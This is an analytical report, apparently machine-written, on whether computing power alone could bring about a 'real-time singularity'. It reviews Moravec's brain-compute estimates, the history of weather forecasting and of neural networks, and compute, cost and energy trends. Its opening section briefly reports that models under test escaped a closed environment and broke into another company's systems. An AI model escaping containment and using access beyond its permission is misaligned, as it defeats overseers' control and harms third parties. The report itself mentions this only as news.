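# Will computing power alone produce a real-time singularity?

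## The claim and its terms

A technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which machines become so capable, or technology changes so fast, that past experience no longer helps predict what comes next. Most people who use the term put it in the future. But on a podcast released on 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, said, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models being tested had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another technology company.

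The Indian Express reported that Altman described the singularity as an exponential curve with no single tipping point. He had expressed the same view in his June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that humanity was "past the event horizon" but that the singularity would come "bit by bit". He called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but acknowledged that this differs from a system rewriting its own code without help. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the essay but criticized its reassuring tone, because he thinks that things go badly by default. Fortune (2025) wrote that new research might support Altman's view.

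The 2026 statement divided people in the industry too. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Elon Musk had announced the singularity a few weeks before Altman, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had spoken in May of its "foothills". It also reports that Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia called such talk "made up". In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, who works on computer networks at Cambridge, said the Hugging Face break-in showed only that a test system was badly isolated.

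Sources define the singularity differently. ABC News described it as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. The Jerusalem Post, in *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible*, described it as the moment when AI gets better than humans at generating results. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reported that Silicon Valley's leaders use the term to mean that AI drives change faster than people can keep up. A chess program that beats every human player but does not improve itself meets The Jerusalem Post's definition within chess, but not ABC News's.

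Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of the AI industry, complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that nobody making the claim had defined the word. He tried several definitions, including technology beyond human control, people who merge with AI through brain implants, and a machine that surpasses the best humans at everything, and thought the world met none of them. Some of his reasons are stronger than others. People can still switch the systems off, which bears directly on control. But his count of expert-level tasks that AI could do, no more than two out of ten, dates from July 2026, and such counts go out of date quickly. People can also agree on a test and still disagree about whether it has been met, as van Rooyen (2026) found with two South African experts in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*.

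The phrase "real-time singularity" has no settled definition in the literature. It might mean a transition that is already under way, as Altman asserts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom The Week quotes, thinks people could live through such a transition without noticing, just as someone falling into a black hole would feel no change when crossing its event horizon. The phrase might also mean a machine that perceives, learns and acts as fast as events happen. The claim about computing power concerns such a machine, so this report uses the second meaning. "Real time" means fast enough to respond to events while the response is still useful.

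### Compute, learning, sensors and software

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a system, counted in operations. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number per second. Forecasters in the 1990s counted in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. For example, if a driverless car's camera delivers 30 pictures a second and its program needs 100 billion FLOP to interpret each one, the car's computer must sustain 3 trillion FLOP/s. A computer with 1 trillion FLOP/s would take a tenth of a second per picture and have to skip two pictures out of three. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, the car would travel 3 metres between interpreted pictures.

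Learning replaces rules that nobody knows how to write, such as rules for recognising a cyclist in heavy rain. In training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output matches the marks people have made on recordings to show where the cyclists are. Inference is running the finished model in the car. Engineers can estimate in advance how much a larger training run will reduce the model's error by using a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates error to the model's size, data or compute. In the simplest arrangement, the parameters stay fixed once the car is on the road. Continual learning would let the car meet a strange layout of roadworks on Monday and handle it better on Tuesday, without a separate round of training in between.

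Sensors turn light, distance or motion into numbers. The car may carry cameras, radar and laser rangefinders, and it also needs brakes and steering to turn numbers back into motion. Mud on a lens removes information that no amount of computing power can restore, though another sensor may partly make up for it. A clean lens is then the bottleneck, meaning an input whose shortage limits the result no matter how much the other inputs increase. The brakes also set a limit. Even if its computer reacts instantly, a car that slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 64 metres to stop from motorway speed.

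Software is the full set of instructions, including the trained model. Other parts combine readings from different sensors, plan a route and check that the brakes responded. Better software can substitute for faster hardware. For example, an algorithm that gave the same answers with a third of the operations would let the slow computer described above keep up with its camera. Researchers express this as effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

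### Three senses of singularity

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who popularized the word "singularity", extends exponential trends until they reach something momentous. The publisher's summary of his book describes brains connected directly to AI and intelligence enhanced a millionfold, by 2045. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), he still presented machines as an exponential expansion of human thought.

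An exponential curve has no special point. A quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in the ten years before any given date and 1,024-fold again in the ten years after it. Altman finds this reassuring, because the curve is smooth even though it looks vertical ahead and flat behind. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects in Live Science that the curve looks the same from every point, so feeling that we are at a critical moment is no evidence that we are. Seth is right, and dating a singularity by acceleration therefore requires an added threshold, such as Kurzweil's merger. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) adds that exponential growth involves no singularity in the mathematical sense. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) therefore reserves the term "strong singularity" for machine intelligence that approaches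 infinity at a finite date, and uses "weak singularity" for machines that merely exceed people.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction, a point where "our old models must be discarded" (*Technological Singularity*, 1993). He argued that greater-than-human intelligence could come from computers, from networks together with their users, from close links between people and computers, or from biology. All but the biological route depend on better hardware, and because hardware had improved steadily, he expected such intelligence within about thirty years. Once it drives progress, he argued, progress will speed up and include the creation of still greater intelligence. People will then be able to foresee the result about as well as animals can foresee human affairs.

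The idea of machines that make better machines comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose 1965 paper both Vinge and Marcus quote. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good left two assumptions unstated in this argument. He assumed that design needs little besides intellect (few slow experiments, no new factories) and that each improvement does not make the next one too much harder to find. Good does not mention the growth of computing power in the argument. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, most talk of AI safety in San Francisco in late 2026 was still about whether such a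 process was near.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) concludes that careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century combine acceleration, a break in history and superintelligence. These need not occur together. If chip makers halved the price of compute every two years for half a century while human engineers did all the design, change would accelerate throughout, but forecasters could extrapolate the trend and no machine would improve another. Vinge thought that without superhuman minds such progress would yield only a glut of technical riches. A drug that doubled human reasoning power would make every forecast unreliable, even if computers stayed the same. An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described could follow decades without acceleration, if a program in one laboratory rewrote itself many times in a week, and it could stop at a limit that engineers had calculated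 beforehand.

### The six premises

The claim that enough computing power will produce a real-time singularity borrows from Kurzweil, Vinge and Good. It needs all of the following.

1. Ideas that waited for compute become workable. A workable idea is a method known in principle that people can now run fast and cheaply enough to be useful. Altman offered a version of this at an Amazon conference, as Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reported: someone whose idea would once have taken years and a full team, or been impossible, will simply be able to build it. He credited AI models with this, so compute enters only indirectly.
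2. Compute keeps growing, for long enough to reach whatever level those ideas require.
3. Learning supplies the software. Given enough compute, training produces the programs that people would otherwise have to invent.
4. The same growth supplies perception and action, through better sensors and capable robots. Altman's 2025 essay, which suggested that useful robots might arrive in 2027, also described robots that build other robots.
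5. The whole can run and learn in real time. Speed is half of this and continual learning the other half. Bostrom told an interviewer in the summer of 2026 that AI lacked continual learning, and compared it to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".
6. The parts then reinforce each other, so that change is sudden. A test of "sudden" needs a measure, and the one adopted here is a discontinuity: a jump in a measured trend equal to many years of progress at the previous rate.

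Vinge came close to the last of these when he wrote that, with computers embedded everywhere, it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly awakened". Altman describes similar loops, in which AI speeds up AI research and robots build data centres, but he expects a smooth transition. Mutual reinforcement and suddenness are therefore separate claims, and someone can accept the first five premises and half of the sixth without expecting a jump.

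The argument depends on all of its premises being true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all of them are true would be about 26 per cent.

### What "alone" means

The claim that computing power alone will produce a real-time singularity means that compute is sufficient, so enough of it will bring the singularity about. A weaker claim is that compute is necessary, meaning that the singularity won't happen without enough of it. A driverless car, for example, needs a computer to drive, but a computer is not enough to make a car drive. Writers on the subject easily blur this distinction. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019) calls human-level general AI the "necessary" condition and its replication and public visibility the "sufficient" ones, but it requires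 all three. Each condition is therefore necessary, and only the three together are sufficient.

The claim that compute is necessary and the claim that it is sufficient require different evidence. A record of AI advances that each followed an increase in compute supports necessity. It doesn't show that compute is sufficient, because new algorithms, data and money may have arrived at the same time. A case where compute was plentiful but the result came only after someone supplied something else would count against sufficiency.

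Vinge argued for something closer to the weak claim, though people often cite him for the strong one. He thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level machines before hardware matched the brain, so he treated such hardware as necessary, or nearly so. He also expected developing the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts, so thinking machines would come only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. Participants at a 1992 workshop he describes disagreed about how far behind hardware was. One minority put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another minority thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge allowed that if the second estimate was right, hardware might level off and the singularity might never come.

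His caveat about software suggests one way change could be sudden. If hardware advances faster than software, the result is a hardware overhang, a stock of compute larger than existing software can exploit. A new method could then use all of it at once. The trigger would be the new method, though, because the compute would already have been available for years.

The claim that computing power alone is enough is absurd if taken literally, since processors do nothing without a program. People who believe it usually mean that, given today's training methods and ordinary engineering, more compute (with the data to match) is enough. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, rejects even that. "I've never really bought into this scaling argument," he said in Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, and he expects progress to depend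 on technical breakthroughs that nobody can schedule. The second version is the one worth testing, because a single missing invention in any of the six premises would refute it.

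## How computing power makes old ideas workable

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the most detailed early case for the first premise, that ideas become workable once there is enough compute to run them. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (1998), he argued that AI programs improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He had been developing the argument since he was a student. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed instead that existing computers were fast enough and the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy joked the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

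Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, replied with an analogy from the history of flight, writing that "With enough power anything will fly." An aircraft with a weak engine needs almost perfect wings, while one with a strong engine can fly badly at first and give its builders something to improve. On this account, computing power helps in two ways. It makes a known but slow method fast enough to use, and it lets researchers test many methods and keep the best.

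### A ladder of machine vision

Moravec's first evidence in the 1998 essay comes from computer vision, where he matched what programs could do with live images to the speed of the computers running them.

| Speed | What a program can do in real time | Moravec's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background | Thirty years of vision research |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex patches of grey | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
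| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads | Long trips by Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicles |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings | Stereo vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

The last row is the clearest example of speed making an idea workable. A robot that needs an hour to find a part in a bin is useless on a production line. A machine a thousand times faster would run the same program in 3.6 seconds. In 1998, though, the figures for 1,000 and 10,000 MIPS were projections that Moravec extrapolated from programs on slower machines.

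Faster machines also changed which methods were worth using. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were written by hand for efficiency. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh its input against many hypotheses, with more parameters than a programmer could sensibly set, so programs that learned them did better. In the late 1980s, programs that read printed text ran on 10-MIPS computers and relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Trainable ones appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. Speech recognition also needed large amounts of recorded speech. Sphinx II, a 1992 program from Carnegie Mellon, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuitry and had learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers.

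Moravec used the same reasoning to explain why AI had disappointed for so long. By his count, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because laboratories spent less on each machine as prices fell. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) traces this decline from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

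Chess was the main exception to the stall. Computer companies lent chess programmers their biggest machines for the publicity, and chess programs rose from a beginner's rating in 1956 to a world champion's in 1997. This supports Moravec's argument, because the field that had the compute advanced while the others stood still. But chess is the comparison's only well-documented case of a field with ample compute, and it has exact rules and an obvious use for extra speed, which is to look further ahead. Moravec credited the progress to a handful of good ideas as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the move sequences that programs could examine.

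### From the retina to the brain

To estimate how much compute a humanlike machine would need, Moravec looked for a piece of the nervous system whose job engineers had already copied. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each carrying the result for one small patch of the image, and it handles about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. The retina is therefore worth

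100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If all nerve tissue computes as much per unit of volume, the whole brain is worth 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

The first half of this calculation rests on working programs, and the second on an assumption about the rest of the brain. Anders Sandberg, who worked on computational neuroscience, questioned that assumption in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998). He wrote that the retina is highly optimised and nearly flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute far more. He also preferred to compare numbers of neurons, and by his figures the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that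 Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his figures imply that it is too large, because his multiplier is smaller than Moravec's and gives an answer between 1 million and 10 million MIPS.

Sandberg's other estimate was higher, at 10 billion MIPS. He divided the cortex into about 100 million columns of neurons, with 100 trillion links between them, each carrying about 100 signals a second, and counted one instruction per signal.

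Moravec replied that volume is the better guide, because evolution can build two small neurons or one large one with the same material and energy. He conceded that the retina is atypical and said he would use another structure if he knew of one with a good counterpart in software. He thought his estimate could be too high, because evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into most nerve tissue, or too low, because the retina has to be thin enough for light to pass through and tissue without that constraint might compute more efficiently.

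Moravec's own estimates of the brain's computing power had already risen a hundredfold. He recounts that comparing switching operations in the 1970s gave him 1 trillion operations per second. The retina method gave 10 trillion in the 1980s, when he scaled it up by neuron count, and 100 trillion when he switched to scaling by volume.

Moravec also offered chess as a check, but it is a weak one. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue's chess chips matched a computer of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction. The result would also fit a brain of 10 billion MIPS if Kasparov applied about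 one part in 3,000 of it.

These disagreements have a fairly small effect on forecasts of when the hardware will be affordable. If the price of compute halves every year, as Moravec assumed, a tenfold error in the estimate moves that date by little more than three years. Even the gap between 1 million and 10 billion MIPS moves it by about thirteen years. The uncertainty about software is different, because even a complete understanding of the retina wouldn't let anyone predict how long it will take to write the program for the rest of the brain.

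### Were these fields short of compute or of knowledge?

The economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's choice of examples. He pointed out that many AI researchers had long avoided vision, speech, handwriting and chess because they thought processor speed limited progress in those fields. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program had. If they were right, Moravec had picked the fields where progress would follow hardware, and he could infer little from the trend about other fields.

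Moravec answered that the avoiders had made a "giant mistake" by trying to capture intelligence through copying conscious reasoning. He argued that most intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether Moravec accepted that knowledge might not accumulate as fast as machines improved. Moravec didn't answer directly. He allowed that if someone gave a few researchers an enormous computer overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore", but he maintained that under current conditions computing power determined the rate of progress.

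Hanson also argued that if progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, a funder could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied with a small model. In it, 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year, and each has a 100-MIPS computer that costs another $100,000 a year. Full AI requires 100 million MIPS, a millionfold improvement, or about twenty doublings. The price of compute halves every year.

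| Researchers | Computer power for each, relative to the start | Year in which full AI becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

These figures are based on dividing only the original computer budget among the remaining researchers. Also spending the saved salaries on computers would nearly double the power available to the last ten researchers and bring the date forward by about another year. Even so, dismissing 99 per cent of the field gains only six or seven years, because the money can be concentrated only once, while the price of computing power keeps falling every year.

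Moravec acknowledged that the dates also depend on the remaining researchers making all the necessary discoveries in time. He doubted that ten people could. Discovery takes trial and error and some luck, he wrote, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". His model therefore has two inputs, compute and attempts, and compute alone does not determine the date. Hanson observed that the model still lacked a formula relating successful trials to machines and people. He added that if extra workers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people.

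Moravec's experience with a parallel computer is another reason to be cautious about counting operations. In 1992 he tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The program repeatedly had to line up two separate grids of data, and communication between the processors took so long that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

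Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, wrote that speed is "just one necessary condition" and that the proper structure of the machine is the other. Moravec and his critics based their arguments on a few decades of AI, during which hardware, methods and data had all changed together. Weather forecasting has a longer record, and its researchers have rerun old methods on new machines.

### Weather forecasting

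Weather forecasting by calculation had to wait for computing power. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a method in 1922. He divided the atmosphere into cells, wrote down the pressure, wind and other quantities in each, and used the laws of physics to calculate their values a short time later. Repeating the calculation extends the forecast. Richardson did the arithmetic by hand for two points in central Europe, and he called computing faster than the weather changes "a dream".

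Richardson's forecast was wrong as well as slow. He calculated that the surface pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals (hPa) in six hours, an absurd figure when normal pressure is about 1,000 hPa. The barometer had in fact stayed nearly steady. *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (Lynch, 2007) reports that a modern computer, using Richardson's grid, equations and starting data, also produced 145 hPa. Faster computing alone would therefore not have corrected his forecast.

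The starting data were at fault. Surface pressure reflects the weight of the air above, so it changes when slightly more air flows into a column than flows out. If errors in the measured wind make air seem to enter one side of a column 200 kilometres wide 1 metre per second faster than it leaves the other, the column appears to gain one part in 200,000 of its air every second. That is about 11 per cent in six hours, which raises the calculated pressure by some 108 hPa. Wind and pressure stay close to balance in the real atmosphere, but Richardson's figures were out of balance, so his calculation produced large, fast waves that did not exist. When Lynch filtered the starting data to restore the balance, the calculated change fell to less than 1 hPa. Lynch (2004) notes in *Richardson's Forecast* that Max Margules had shown in 1904 that attempts to predict pressure changes in this way would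 fail.

Richardson would have met a second obstacle if he had carried on. In 1928 three mathematicians, Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy, showed that such a calculation goes wrong unless each time step is short enough. Roughly, the step must not exceed the time that the fastest wave takes to cross one cell:

time step ≤ width of cell ÷ speed of fastest wave.

For cells 700 kilometres wide and waves travelling at 300 metres per second, the limit on the time step is about 39 minutes, so Richardson's steps were too long for his grid.

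The meteorologist Jule Charney got round both obstacles by simplifying the equations to remove the fast waves, which have little effect on the weather. If the fastest remaining motion is 50 metres per second, the same cells allow steps of nearly four hours, and the forecast needs a sixth of the arithmetic. In its simplest form, Charney's system treats the atmosphere as a single layer and assumes that each parcel of air keeps its total spin, which is its own rotation plus the part it gets from the Earth's. It also starts from pressure charts alone, so it doesn't need the troublesome wind measurements.

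Charney's group ran this version in 1950 on ENIAC, an early electronic computer with 18,000 valves, and made four one-day forecasts. Each took about a day, including the handling of punched cards, so the team could only just keep up with the weather when nothing failed. According to NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, breakdowns pushed the first forecast past 24 hours. The mathematician John von Neumann, who started the project, estimated that one person would have needed five years to do the calculations by hand, so in this case it was computing power that made the method workable.

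The forecasts were of mixed quality. Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, compared them with the simplest prediction, that nothing would change. The no-change prediction had a smaller average error in three of the four cases. But three of the ENIAC forecasts were clearly better at predicting the differences in pressure from place to place, which drive the wind.

Lynch then ran the same method on a laptop. The main part of each forecast took about 30 milliseconds, roughly three million times faster than in 1950, and the results were very similar to the originals. Lynch and Lynch (2008), in *Forecasts by PHONIAC*, repeated one of the forecasts on a mobile phone in under a second. When Lynch restored a small term that Charney's group had left out of the equation, the typical error fell in all four cases, by between 5 and 12 per cent. ENIAC could have run the better equation, but Lynch adds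 that the 1950 team couldn't test alternatives without considerable effort, which supports Moravec's point about the value of experiments that are easy to run.

More elaborate models didn't automatically do better either. In the 1950s, models with several layers performed worse than the single-layer one, so forecasters went back to it. Richardson's fuller equations came into routine use only in 1966, first in Germany and then in Washington, once meteorologists had learned to balance the starting data and had computers fast enough for short time steps. By then, balloons carrying radio instruments had also begun to supply regular measurements from the upper air, and satellites later filled many of the gaps over the oceans. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, credit three decades of improvements in forecasts at the European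 Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts to better models, more observations and better ways of turning observations into a starting state.

Forecasts have improved slowly and steadily since then. Bauer (2015) puts the gain at about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is now as accurate as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. Lynch estimates that the European Centre's 2006 computer was about ten billion times as fast as ENIAC. If forecasts improved at the same rate throughout that period, each extra day of useful forecast came with a nearly hundredfold increase in compute, as well as better equations and observations.

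Part of the reason is that halving the width of the cells quadruples their number and, under the time-step rule, doubles the number of steps, so the work grows eightfold even if the number of layers stays the same. The other part is chaos, which makes small errors in the starting state grow until they spoil the forecast, and faster arithmetic doesn't remove those errors.

### Neural networks up to 2012

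Neural networks look like a better case for Moravec, because the idea dates from the 1950s and succeeded on hardware that nobody could have built then. A neural network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes on an output. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A simple rule adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong.

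Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the limits of such machines in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The best-known example is a unit with two inputs that should output 1 when exactly one of them is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The unit must output 1 when only the first input is on, so a > t, and when only the second is on, so b > t. It must output 0 when both are off, so t ≥ 0, and when both are on, so a + b ≤ t. But the first two conditions make a + b greater than 2t, which is at least t because t ≥ 0. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so a faster computer would not help.

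Networks with a layer of units between input and output can solve the problem, but researchers needed a way to set the inner weights. Backpropagation lets them do this by replacing the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that they can use calculus to work backwards from the output and find how much each weight contributed to the error. Several people derived the mathematics earlier, but David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. A lack of computing power doesn't explain the wait for backpropagation, because a network for the two-input problem needs only nine adjustable numbers, and a large computer of the 1960s could have trained it.

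Compute mattered more once networks had to read images. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network on about 7,000 handwritten digits from American postcodes. This kind of network applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, so it needs far fewer of them. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network misread 5 per cent of new digits. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist, rebuilt it in 2022 with similar images and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, and it still misread about 4 per cent. As with the ENIAC forecasts, faster hardware roughly reproduced the old result, and the improvement came from newer training methods, which cut the errors by some 60 per cent without any extra images.

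In 2010, however, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland came close to showing that compute could be enough. They used ordinary backpropagation on a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits and brought the error rate down to 0.35 per cent, a record at the time. They added larger networks, many distorted copies of the training images, and graphics cards, which are processors made for video games that do thousands of simple calculations at once. Backpropagation was by then more than twenty years old. But the digits already had labels, and distorting them was an easy way to make more labelled examples.

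There was no such collection of photographs of everyday things until Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues presented ImageNet in 2009. They gathered millions of pictures from the internet and paid online workers to check what each one showed. An annual contest gave every team the same 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won it with a convolutional network. The correct category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

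The processors were essential. Krizhevsky trained the network for five to six days on two graphics cards. If the cards ran at a combined 1 trillion FLOP/s, about a third of their rated speed, they performed about 500 million billion operations in six days. One of Moravec's 1-MIPS machines would have needed more than 16,000 years for the same work, and a 500-MIPS machine of 1998 more than thirty years.

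Labelled data was just as necessary, because the network had 60 million parameters and would have memorised a small collection instead of learning from it. But every team had the same images, and the best entries of the previous two years had used contest data of the same kind without coming close, so the data can't explain the margin of victory. Rivals could also buy graphics cards in a shop, so the cards can't fully explain it either. The winners also changed the method. They used a simpler kind of unit that, in a test on smaller images, reached a given level of error six times faster, a sixfold gain in effective compute for that task. They also switched off half the units in some layers at random during training, which reduced memorisation. They reported that the network overfitted badly if they left out either this step or the altered copies of the images they had added to the training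 data.

No experiment at the time separated the three contributions, and they probably multiplied one another's effects, since a network of that size needed all of them. The first premise therefore holds in a restricted form. Too little compute kept Richardson's scheme and large neural networks out of use for decades, but both also needed new methods and new data, which more speed would not have supplied. Cireşan's work on digit recognition is the exception because the methods and data it needed already existed.

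Faster computers can make an old idea workable when a program for it already exists, but many of the speculative ideas in the singularity argument are at a much earlier stage. Moravec could calculate that finding objects in clutter needed 10,000 MIPS because he could time an existing program that did it. He had no such program for a humanlike mind, so his figure of 100 million MIPS estimates how powerful a computer it would need but doesn't explain how to program one.

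## How long computing power can keep growing

The second premise is that computing power keeps growing until it reaches whatever level the speculative ideas need. Nobody knows that level, and Moravec's estimate for the brain is no longer a very useful target. One H100, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard for comparison, is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a thousand trillion), ten times his figure if one instruction counts as one FLOP. Companies have trained single models on a hundred thousand such chips, so the premise depends on how much more computing power they can add, and how fast.

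### Three growth rates

"Computing power" can mean the operations a chip performs each second, the operations a dollar buys, or the total operations used to train a model. These grow at very different rates.

Chips improve the most slowly. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that their performance on 16-bit numbers grew 36 per cent a year. Chips gain more performance when programs use shorter numbers, because each operation then needs less circuitry.

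Operations per dollar have grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a page regularly updated by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI divided the total rated performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. The estimate covers only twelve quarters, and its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36 to 66 per cent. Operations per dollar grew by 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones. Still, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same average, about 50 per cent a year, for the past six decades.

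The compute used for the largest language models has grown much faster, fivefold a year since 2020, or about ten-thousandfold in all. The recent part of this trend is less certain because Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025 (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

### What fivefold growth costs

Better chips explain only a small part of the growth in training compute, and money has to supply most of the rest:

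training compute = spending × operations per dollar.

The growth factors multiply in the same way, so if compute grows fivefold a year and operations per dollar grow 1.4-fold, spending must grow by 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6-fold a year. If operations per dollar grow at the measured rate of 1.49-fold, spending must grow about 3.4-fold, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year.

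If spending grows 3.4 times a year, it will be about 425 times as high after five years, or 250 to 670 times given the confidence interval for chips. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 that cost $28,000 and ran at 30 per cent of its rated speed for four years would perform about 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, so the run used up about $370 million worth of chips. A run five years further along the trend would use up about $157 billion worth, before electricity, buildings and staff. If that run lasted nine months and the chips lasted four years, the company would need more than $800 billion worth of chips.

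Companies have also raised training compute by leaving the chips running for longer. Epoch AI found that training time had grown 1.4-fold a year and accounted for about a third of the growth since 2018. They can't do this much longer, because a company that wants the best model by a given date loses out if it starts too early and commits itself to old hardware and methods. If hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, the two together improve 4.05-fold. In a simple model, the value of a run that lasts L years is then proportional to

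L ÷ 4.05^L,

which is highest when L is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027. After that, the computers used for a run would themselves have to become five times as powerful every year to sustain the trend, instead of about 3.6 times.

### Electricity, memory and chip factories

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that leading chips do 40 per cent more work per watt each year, so the power that new chips need rises by about 80 per cent a year. Builders can finish a gigawatt data centre in about two years, whereas large American power plants have historically taken two to six. A site may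 also have to wait for a connection to the grid.

Electricity delays particular sites, but it is unlikely to stop growth in computing power this decade. According to a Stanford course page, energy is the tightest constraint, growing at 15 per cent a year, and usable compute can grow no faster. Chip sales are growing ten times as fast. However, AI still uses a small share of the world's electricity, so its share can rise, and companies can burn gas on site instead of waiting for the grid. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, as summarised in *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year without a crisis.

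Patel is more worried about memory. An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data unless it has high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside it. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put memory at nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips. Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, and argues that until supply improves, no amount of money will get a data centre running.

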